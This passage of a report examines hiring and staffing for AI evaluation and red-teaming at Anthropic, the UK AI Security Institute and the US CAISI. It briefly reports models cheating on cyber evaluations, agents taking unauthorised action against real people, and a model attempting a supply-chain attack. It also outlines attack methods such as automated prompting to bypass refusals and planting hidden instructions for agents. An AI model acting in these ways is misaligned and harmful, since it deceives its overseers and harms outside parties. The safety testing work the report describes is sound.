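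Anthropic responded by launching the Cyber Mission the same day. One part provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport. Another offers open-source projects free, regular scans, drawing on what Anthropic learned from Glasswing. The Frontier Red Team's page features this scanner, along with a project in which staff used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries. The team wanted people with deep security experience for work like this. These projects also make evaluation and red-teaming jobs even harder to count, because an engineer protecting a water company's computers is using an AI model rather than testing one.

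### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations, and Goldman reports that its red-teamers are closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's are. The company also has a safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists it among twelve developers with such policies. METR found that the policies it studied tie thresholds of dangerous capability to commitments to evaluate models.

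This is good evidence that Google DeepMind has a continuing need for testers, but it contains no headcount, so it cannot support a growth rate like the one for the Frontier Red Team. The size of the AI red team that Google set up early in 2023 cannot serve as a starting figure either, because that was mainly a security team and a later count of frontier safety researchers would measure something else.

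Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, is the oldest of the large developers' groups. Microsoft is also on METR's list, but security concerns were enough for it to create red-team jobs five years before Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Meta had about 20 internal red-teamers in 2023, among the 350 people who red-teamed Llama 2. This figure provides a baseline but does not show growth by itself, and any comparison with a later figure would have to exclude contractors from both.

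Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are also on METR's list. Their policies commit them to testing but don't show how many people do it. A developer can meet such a commitment with a dedicated team, with researchers who run safety tests alongside other work, or by paying an outside evaluator. The twelve companies on the list also include Nvidia and smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic, and having a policy doesn't necessarily mean that a company has a department of testers.

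### How a safety framework turns into posts

The link between rules and jobs is easiest to see in Anthropic's policy. One of its thresholds concerns whether a model significantly helps someone obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Applying that threshold requires deciding what counts as significant help. In 2023 the company proposed comparing what people achieve with a model to what they achieve with a search engine. That comparison is a research project in itself, and it requires specialists in the weapons as well as in AI.

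Heaton listed the tasks of the people who build the test, including designing the evaluations with outside experts, building sealed environments to run them in, writing software to analyse the results, and getting the best possible performance out of the model. A 2025 Anthropic vacancy for this work is direct evidence that a framework led to hiring. In it, the company wrote that it was building a team for "gold standard" evaluations of catastrophic risks, and that the work was "at the core" of carrying out the policy.

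A test result that suggests danger creates more work. After the Frontier Red Team's assessments, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution. The company then had to block dangerous requests and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Engineers build these protections, and red-teamers test them by attacking them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* can also create jobs in documentation and review. Under version 3.0 (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports and provides for outside reviewers. In the August report, Anthropic defends detailed claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and somebody has to assemble the evidence for each one. Claude reviewed part of the report.

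Each new model release requires another round of tests, and some old tests will have become too easy to be informative. The Frontier Red Team's March 2025 findings came from four model releases in a year. A changed threshold may also require a new test. Anthropic changed two thresholds in its August 2026 report, one for weapons and one for the automation of AI research.

Staffing grows more slowly than the number of releases, however, because a well-built test can be reused. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each model takes 30 person-weeks to test, and building and maintaining the tests takes another 200 person-weeks a year. The total is 4 × 30 + 200 = 320 person-weeks, or about seven full-time posts at 45 working weeks each. With eight releases, the total rises to 440 person-weeks, or about ten posts. If automation then halves the time each round takes, the developer again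 needs about seven. These numbers are invented, but they show why building new tests matters so much for employment.

### Whether the frameworks really caused the hiring

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people worried about dangerous capabilities set up a team before the company published its safety policy. Graham's team at Anthropic began in 2022 and was openly recruiting in July 2023, two months before the first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team before it published the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy explains why the work became regular and why the company could advertise for engineers to do it, but not why it already had testers.

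Anthropic also had publicity and political reasons to hire. Unlike similar groups elsewhere, its Frontier Red Team has an explicit duty to publicise its findings, and in 2026 the company wanted its cyber researchers to build demonstrations for policymakers. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that placing the team under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. Clark said the team's main purpose was to produce safety insights, although he expected its work to eventually lead to a far larger market for AI. Both accounts can be true, and jobs that serve two purposes are less likely to be cut than jobs that exist only to satisfy a single rule.

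A framework protects testing but not the team that does it, because the developer can give the tests to another department or an outside organisation, or rewrite the policy to require fewer of them. OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 while keeping its Framework, but the company denies disbanding the team. Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team into the Institute a few weeks after version 3.0 of its policy took effect. The merger came with plans to expand, and there is no sign that it cut testers, but the team now shares a leader, and that leader's attention, with economists and social scientists.

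Anthropic can also automate some of its red-teaming. From April to September 2026 it paid outsiders to attack the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It then tested an automated red-teaming system on the same eight questions against three generations of the filters. Anthropic reported in October that the system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Outsiders who compete for bounties are most at risk of losing work to such systems. Anthropic still needed staff to build the automated attacker, and will need them to improve it when the filters change.

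## The UK AI Security Institute

AI developers seldom disclose how many testers they employ, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published several counts of its technical staff. The institute began as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, as Computer Weekly reported. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June, the taskforce's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate in April to join the department.

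### From one researcher to more than a hundred technical staff

Hogarth at first measured the team by its combined years of experience. In September 2023, the newly renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its researchers had over 50 years' experience of frontier AI between them, up from Rajkumar's three. Its second progress report, seven weeks later, put the total at 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The measure suited an organisation trying to prove it could attract experts, but it is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because one professor with twenty years' experience counts as much as ten engineers with two years each.

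In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) gave the first headcount in *AI Safety Institute*, reporting 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of experience, or about 7.3 years each. If the average was the same the previous autumn, the Taskforce had about seven researchers in September and about twenty at the end of October. Most of the first recruits would then have arrived in the weeks before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put the Taskforce on a longer-term basis as the AI Safety Institute.

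Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024. The institute had more than 30 on 20 May that year, according to its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024). Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in *Our First Year* that November, and Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, wrote only that the team had grown.

The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new director, lists over 100 technical staff and approximately 200 staff in total. The minister for AI repeated the figure for technical staff in October (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), and the institute still used "100+" on its website late in the year.

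| Date | Technical staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| September 2023 | about 7 | Estimate from combined experience |
| October 2023 | about 20 | Estimate from combined experience |
| February 2024 | 23 | "Technical researchers" |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | "Technical researchers" |
| June 2026 | over 100 | "Technical staff", out of about 200 employees |
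| October 2026 | over 100 | "Technical experts" |

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", which seems to contradict this series. Only weeks later, AISI advertised for someone to help lead about 200 people, and it can't have doubled in that time. The newspaper most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the whole workforce, leaving out policy, operations, delivery and national security staff. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* seems to have made a similar mistake two years earlier. It reported "just over 30 London staff", which matches the number of technical researchers AISI had announced.

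Mixing the two kinds of count would distort the growth rate badly. Going from 30 technical researchers in 2024 to 200 employees of all kinds in 2026 would imply a doubling time of less than nine months. The like-for-like comparison is 30 with 100, over the 24 months from spring 2024 to spring 2026. The growth factor is 100 ÷ 30 = 3.33, and its natural logarithm is about 1.204, so:

doubling time = 24 × 0.693 ÷ 1.204 ≈ 13.8 months

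Starting instead from the 23 researchers in February 2024 gives about 13 months, so the result does not depend on one early count. This is also shorter than the roughly 20 months estimated for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, although that estimate covers only nine months and a much smaller group.

Both counts are minimums, however. If "more than 30" meant 35, the doubling time would be nearly 16 months, and if "over 100" meant 120, it would be 12. The label also changed from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", and the newer label may include programme managers and security specialists. If 15 of the 100 were in such roles and the 2024 count excluded them, the doubling time would be about 16 months.

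If AISI's technical staff doubled steadily every 14 months, it would have passed 50 around March 2025, three months after Hogarth's deadline. AISI may have hired faster at first and slower later, or the reverse. An unchanged figure of "100+" from June to late 2026 is equally consistent with AISI having stopped hiring and with it having hired another twenty people.

### How a government department hired them

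The Taskforce was formally an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth described it as a start-up inside government. The Frontier AI Taskforce explained that the department's most senior official was accountable for its spending, the Treasury applied its usual controls, and the normal conflict-of-interest rules applied to recruits. Its advantage was political backing. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, and the first director, Oliver Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office. Leading AI companies had also promised the Taskforce deep access to their models, so researchers could study unreleased models without working for the companies that built them.

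In the second progress report, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge he had faced, and wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He recruited well-known people early and used their names to attract others. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI, joined in October 2023. Geoffrey Irving followed from Google DeepMind, where he had led a safety team. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". In the report that announced Irving's appointment, Hogarth invited researchers who wanted to work with Irving and the other research directors to apply.

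The Taskforce also borrowed staff from other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined on secondment to develop tests for social harms. Outside organisations, including ARC Evals (later METR) and the security company Trail of Bits, supplied expertise that the small team lacked. By February 2024 AISI had more than 20 such partners.

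Borrowing staff from other organisations was quick, but some of them soon left. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped set up the research programme, returned to his university work and advocacy after about six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had moved to a looser collaboration by February 2024. Secondments also make jobs in the field harder to count, because the lending and borrowing organisations may both include the same person in their figures.

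In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, the civil service regulator, for a faster way to hire. Civil servants are normally hired through open competition, but the people AISI wanted were used to going from application to first day in a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. For AISI it piloted "class approvals", which authorised several exempt appointments, within agreed limits, before AISI had chosen the individuals. AISI had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews and report on whom it appointed. The Commission approved a small number of appointments at first, raised the allowance as AISI's reporting improved, and later extended the method to other organisations.

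The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the best-paid of these recruits. It includes 15 AISI appointments that the institute reported between April and October 2025, all temporary and approved for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is a senior civil service grade, but only a few of these people ran anything large, and AISI was using pay and grades meant for senior officials to hire people who write code. The roles include a head of testing, a head of alignment, research engineers, four people in software engineering, a technical programme manager and a chief information security officer.

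AISI made at least fifteen fixed-term hires in those months. The register omits exempt appointments below that pay band, people whose names the Commission withheld, and anyone who accepted a post but never started. It also excludes people hired through ordinary competition, so it can't show what share of AISI's recruits were temporary.

### A narrower remit and new specialisms

AISI began testing unreleased models around the start of 2024. Its staff worked on four subjects: misuse of AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, AI's effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of developers' safeguards.

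On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* reports that the government gave it a national security remit and removed its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact objected. Adam Beaumont, who became director later that year, described the new remit as clearer and more focused.

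AISI continued to work on AI's effects on society after it was renamed. The register of 2025 appointments includes a lead research engineer for societal impacts and a data scientist for "societal resilience", and in December AISI published a study with over 76,000 participants on how chatbots persuade people. The government had narrowed AISI's topics, but there is no public evidence that it cut research posts to do so.

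The first visible recruitment under the new remit came in July 2025, when AISI sought experts in cybercrime. UKTN found two advertised roles, one to lead the work on criminal misuse and the other for a research engineer to test how AI agents, and models that handle images or sound as well as text, could assist criminals. AISI planned to model the risks, do technical research and design interventions, but had not yet decided what the interventions would be. In early 2026, according to its list of publications, AISI published a method for measuring how much models help with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

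Cybersecurity became even more prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public. The New York Times reported that no other government body outside the United States had access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued the steady improvement of earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises and did significantly better than they had on multi-step simulated attacks. One of these simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

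Six days is much less than the several weeks that AISI's staff had estimated for a full round of testing, but the cyber tests were only part of such a round, and AISI may have received the model before the announcement. The institute had also spent two years building the simulations and the software that runs them, including Inspect, a free evaluation framework used by other governments and some developers.

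The number of models AISI tested each year barely rose as its staff grew. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models in AISI's first year, and Beaumont put the running total at more than 30 thirteen months later. If the technical staff roughly doubled in that period, as steady growth would imply, the extra people mostly did deeper tests or other research. By 2026 AISI was studying whether models would sabotage safety research, attacking the monitors that developers use to watch their own models, and developing ways to control models that might be misaligned.

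The tests had also become harder to run and interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score is therefore weak evidence of capability until someone checks how the model got it. Later that summer AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It spent part of the autumn rebuilding the security of its test environment and investigating why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the target relies on). OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents that year, and all three organisations took on security and investigation work that few people would have considered part of an evaluator's job in 2023.

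The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, with applications closing on 30 August 2026. The manager would turn vague research questions into plans with milestones, find out what was blocking the researchers, and deal with other departments. They needed to understand frontier AI well enough to challenge researchers, but did not have to be a researcher. AISI said that over the next twelve months the team would have to work faster and on more complex evaluations than ever before. The advertisement is itself modest evidence of growth, because a small team that needs a full-time organiser has usually outgrown informal coordination.

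The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepted applications to its *Misuse Red Team* until 30 September from research scientists and engineers at every level from junior to principal. It wanted people who had published machine-learning research and could write software that attacks safeguards automatically, whereas OpenAI had recruited chemists and lawyers to test GPT-4. The New York Times watched four of the team's members at work in May. When a chatbot refused to help with a biological weapon, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The team took about six hours to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice.

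Candidates could face up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, so AISI was unlikely to hire within the one week its recruits were used to. The advertisement did not include the number of posts.

### Funding, and the extra £120 million

The £100 million of 2023 was the first of several large sums. In May 2026, The New York Times put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million that year. AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. The £360 million is about five and a half times that, so it must cover several years, and it may well include the original £100 million.

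AISI's £66 million budget works out to about £330,000 for each of its roughly 200 employees, more than twice the maximum salary of £145,000 a year for most staff. Even after pensions and offices, much of the budget must therefore go on other things, such as computing, contractors and grants. One grant programme, the Alignment Project, had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams by mid-2026, including money from AISI's partners. These grants pay for jobs in universities and nonprofits that are not counted in AISI's headcount.

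On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute ahead of his Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives three purposes for the money: testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards to reduce those risks. The work on standards had begun twelve days earlier, when AISI published its view of which practices frontier developers most urgently need.

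HM Treasury described the work this money would fund, but not the number of posts. Its effect on hiring depends partly on how long it has to last. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60% of the present budget. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, or about 36%. AISI's researchers found in 2026 that limited computing power can make a model look less capable than it is, so much of the money could go on chips rather than staff.

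The same package might also make recruitment harder. It included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Neither is part of AISI, and both will presumably compete with it for biologists and security researchers.

### New leaders in 2026

Ilott led the institute until autumn 2025, when he moved to a more senior post in DSIT. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported that Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced him as interim director. Transformer saw the appointment as confirming the turn towards national security. Leung was by then both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so neither of the top two jobs had a permanent, full-time holder.

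In June 2026, AISI advertised for a director to lead policy, national security and operations as an equal partner to a chief research officer, who would run the science. The arrangement suits an institute where about half the staff are technical. AISI wanted someone who could build an institution and advise ministers under pressure. It accepted candidates without deep technical knowledge if they could acquire it quickly.

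By the end of November the director was Henry de Zoete, a former technology investor who had advised an earlier prime minister on AI. He signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) with Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, who has worked at AISI since it began. Leung had given up both of her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons, and became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Late in 2026 AISI listed two research directors, Chris Summerfield of Oxford and Pawan Mudigonda, previously of Google DeepMind, but no chief research officer.

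The institute has had three directors in three years, a high turnover, though lower than that of OpenAI's Preparedness team. Hogarth has remained chair throughout, and the institute has kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties.

### The argument over legal powers

AISI can't require companies to give it access to their models. Developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let governments test their models, and have mostly done so. But in September 2026 the White House asked them to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI got its access back after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted.

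Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee's MPs argued that a voluntary system doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a developer will report an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The New York Times reported that developers don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their models. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders struggle to judge how well the arrangement works.

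In November 2024 AISI leaders Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they expected to give it more power and independence. Two years later the MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. In October 2026 Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which commits it to very little.

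Defenders of the voluntary approach can cite its results. The New York Times reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its red team reports the gaps to the companies, which try to fix them and report back. Some of this work needs more cooperation than a law could easily compel. To attack a developer's internal monitors, for instance, AISI's staff need the developer's engineers to explain how the monitors work. The MPs who want new laws also want voluntary cooperation protected and strengthened.

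A British law would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that received contrary instructions from Washington would still have to disobey one of the two governments. The 17-day interruption is therefore good evidence that AISI's access is fragile, but weaker evidence that a statute would have prevented the interruption.

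AISI's testers would have work even without early access, because they can evaluate any model once it is public, including those with downloadable weights. In 2026 they found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests come too late to influence the release of a closed model, but the government can learn from them what criminals will soon be able to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers and to study how governments could verify claims about AI systems. Some of their proposals would need ministers to widen AISI's mandate. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

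New powers would probably create jobs, though perhaps not at AISI. The MPs stress that AISI is not a regulator and that the government should decide what risk is acceptable. If Parliament gave enforcement powers to another body, that body would need lawyers and inspectors, as well as either its own testers or a lot of AISI's time.

### Pay and the loss of staff to industry

Critics also worry that AISI can't keep its staff, since companies pay far more. The New York Times found that many of them had turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some described their time in government as a "tour of duty", which implies a temporary stay. The MPs said access to talent was one of two things that had made AISI's work possible and now needed protecting.

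AISI publishes no figures for departures, so it is harder to establish how many people have left for industry. None of the best-known people to leave or step back went to an AI company. Krueger returned to academic work, Chowdhury returned to her other projects, and Leung combined advisory posts with Stanford. They are too few and too senior to be representative of the engineers, whom companies would be most likely to poach.

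AISI's supporters reply that low pay has not stopped it from growing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite its salaries, and a threefold increase in technical staff over two years supports them. But that increase is net of departures, and there could have been many. If 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, an institute has to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size.

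Turnover has some benefits. A former AISI tester who joins a developer may improve its internal evaluations, and people from industry bring recent knowledge of how companies build models. But testers may also be judging a past or future employer. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic after he became chair, and the Taskforce applied the government's usual restrictions on jobs taken after leaving. These measures address the clearest conflicts, but a tester who hopes to work for a company still has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as outside evaluators do.

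Whether the 15 senior-paid specialists in the 2025 register leave depends partly on their contracts, because their approved terms end at various points in 2027. AISI will then have to find a way to keep them or replace them in a more expensive market.

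## The US institute under three names

The American government's testing body is about as old as AISI, but it has had a far smaller budget and much less stable leadership. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST writes voluntary guidance and does not regulate companies, so its testers, like Britain's, depend on companies' cooperation.

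The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Most of its work continued under each new name.

### The first institute, 2023 to early 2025

The British taskforce reported its early growth as a count of researchers, while the US institute announced executives. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, named five new leaders. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety, and the others took charge of vision, operations, advice and international engagement. They joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, whom the department had announced in February. The institute therefore had seven named leaders within six months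 of its founding, but this list doesn't show how many testers worked under them.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. According to NIST's list of the institute's news, the institute and AISI also jointly tested a model before its release, and an international network of testing bodies held its first meeting in San Francisco.

In January 2025 staff published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read during a task. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers, staff built an imitation of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then plant malicious instructions there and see whether an agent obeyed them.

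Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris. By May the institute had "narrowly" avoided major cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting programme, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Federal agencies can dismiss recent recruits more easily than established staff, and the institute, little more than a year old, probably employed mostly recent recruits. There is no reliable public count of how many people resigned in those months.

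### A new name and seventeen tasks

Axios expected the new name to keep the word "safety", but the name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June dropped it. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But an early draft of the announcement, which one of Axios' sources had seen, gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before.

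The work expanded in July 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended actions for the federal government. Over 25 of them name NIST, and CAISI received 17 tasks. These cover security research, national security evaluations, measurement science, voluntary standards, coordination between agencies, and analysis of AI competition with other countries. Some of this is ordinary evaluation work, such as building and updating tests for dangerous capabilities. Other parts are more political, such as research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

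CAISI's budget did not grow with its list of tasks. The institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Divided equally among the seventeen tasks, that would be about $590,000 each for the year.

CAISI used outside experts to add testing capacity without adding anyone to its payroll. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, through which specialists from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other agencies help evaluate models. It also had research agreements with organisations including METR, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

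CAISI also built an automated red-teaming system that finds attacks by evolutionary search. It tries many variants, keeps those that work best, and alters them again. This lets staff measure how much effort it takes to break each model, which a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks cannot measure.

### The recruitment drive of winter 2025–26

CAISI's most visible attempt to grow began on 19 December 2025, when NIST published *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It invited registrations from software engineers, AI researchers, hackers, biosecurity specialists, structural biologists and measurement experts. The options included federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. CAISI called itself "a startup within government", much as Hogarth had described the British taskforce.

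The form was not a job application, so the responses would be poor evidence of hiring even if NIST published them. Vacancies are better evidence. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes the first, for a research scientist to design evaluations of AI systems in real use. The job offered $120,579 to $195,200 a year. NIST accepted applications from 4 to 29 December but released that notice on the 19th, so anyone who first learned of the job from it had ten days to apply.

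CAISI advertised more jobs in February. Its Agent Security team sought research engineers and scientists at $121,785 to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), a copy of the official advertisement. Both ends of that range were 1% higher than in December. CAISI also sought a specialist in offensive hacking, someone to evaluate AI models used in biology, and a "Member of Technical Staff" (a title common at AI developers) to track progress in American and foreign AI.

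NIST said in the Agent Security vacancy that it might hire more people from the same pool of applicants, so the number of advertisements doesn't show how many people it hired.

In its March 2026 slides, a month after a round of job advertisements had closed, NIST asked its advisers how it could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers". Its managers evidently still thought hiring was too slow.

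The budget at least limits the size of the staff. The middle of the February pay range is about $160,000. If benefits add a third, each employee costs roughly $213,000 a year, and $10 million would pay for at most 47 people, with nothing left for computing, travel or offices. AISI's spending gives a lower estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, so AISI spends about $400,000 per employee. At that rate, $10 million would support 25 people.

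CAISI may have had more money than this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which would raise the two estimates to about 70 and 38. The difference could come from other NIST funds. Staff on loan from other agencies could also make the number of people working there higher than the budget suggests. These estimates are limits on CAISI's plausible size and aren't headcounts, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate like AISI's.

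### Pay, procedure and citizenship

CAISI's February pay range topped out at the federal ceiling for such posts, more than $50,000 below the lowest base salary METR offered its researchers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged at a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more at a company. He said the government therefore needed an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", a phrase AISI's staff had already used about their own jobs.

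NIST tried to speed up hiring by advertising the February posts under direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when an occupation has a "severe shortage of candidates". This let NIST choose any qualified applicant without the ranking and preference for military veterans that federal hiring normally requires.

Even this quicker route had several stages. The Agent Security vacancy stayed open for 20 days. Personnel staff then had to decide who was eligible and refer them to the hiring official. Applicants needed a year of specialised experience at a set federal grade or its equivalent, and had to show attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving in a résumé of no more than two pages. Education could not count towards the experience requirement, so someone with a new PhD in machine learning had to present their research as work experience.

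Successful applicants had to take a drug test, and they had to disclose their finances within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Disclosure matters more here than in most government jobs because staff who come from an AI developer may own shares in a company whose models they would test.

The jobs were also insecure. NIST could require a one-year trial period, after which employment would end unless the government certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. It could extend an appointment to as long as four years without a new competition. These terms may be acceptable to someone planning a short stint in government, but they are less attractive to an engineer with a permanent job, particularly one who remembers the threatened cuts of 2025.

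CAISI jobs require US citizenship, so permanent residents and foreign researchers at American universities and AI companies cannot apply, and better pay or quicker paperwork would not change that. One argument for the rule is security, because CAISI works closely with intelligence and defence agencies and sees unreleased models. But the evaluations it is mandated to lead are unclassified, so the rule also excludes foreign researchers from work that might not require a clearance. Staff must also work in person in Washington or San Francisco, although NIST allows other arrangements for some forms of engagement.

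Guest research posts and agreements with outside organisations are some ways around these limits, but they suit a defined project better than a test that must start within days of a developer handing over a model.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, five large American developers then had such agreements.

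According to NIST's March slides, its existing memoranda with developers gave staff privileged access to models before and after release. The two sides could share results in confidence and use them to improve safeguards. The companies also waived their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid users to attack the models. If the May agreements had similar terms, CAISI gained the right to do far more evaluation and red-teaming than before, with no additional money for it that year.

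Political interest in the work was also rising. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free AI from government constraints. Axios attributed the change to models that could find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos had also made cyber testing more urgent at AISI.

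CAISI's public role did not grow with the demand for testing. Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. A week later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) added that testing would move towards a classified process under national security agencies. The Standing is a little-known outlet, and its figure of more than 40 published CAISI evaluations looks wrong, since NIST's news list contains only a handful. The figure probably includes tests that CAISI completed but never made public.

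The pause was also narrower, or shorter, than some later accounts suggest. CAISI must have published its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the order to stop, because the Chinese company Z.ai did not release that model until 16 June. An assessment of GLM-5.3, released in August, followed. ABC News nevertheless reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The newest items on NIST's list are guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

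Publication affects recruitment as well as public knowledge. In December CAISI had offered its new research scientist the chance to write papers for publication. Researchers build careers on such papers, and an employer that pays less than industry loses one of its few advantages if it can't promise them the chance to publish.

### Two directors in three months

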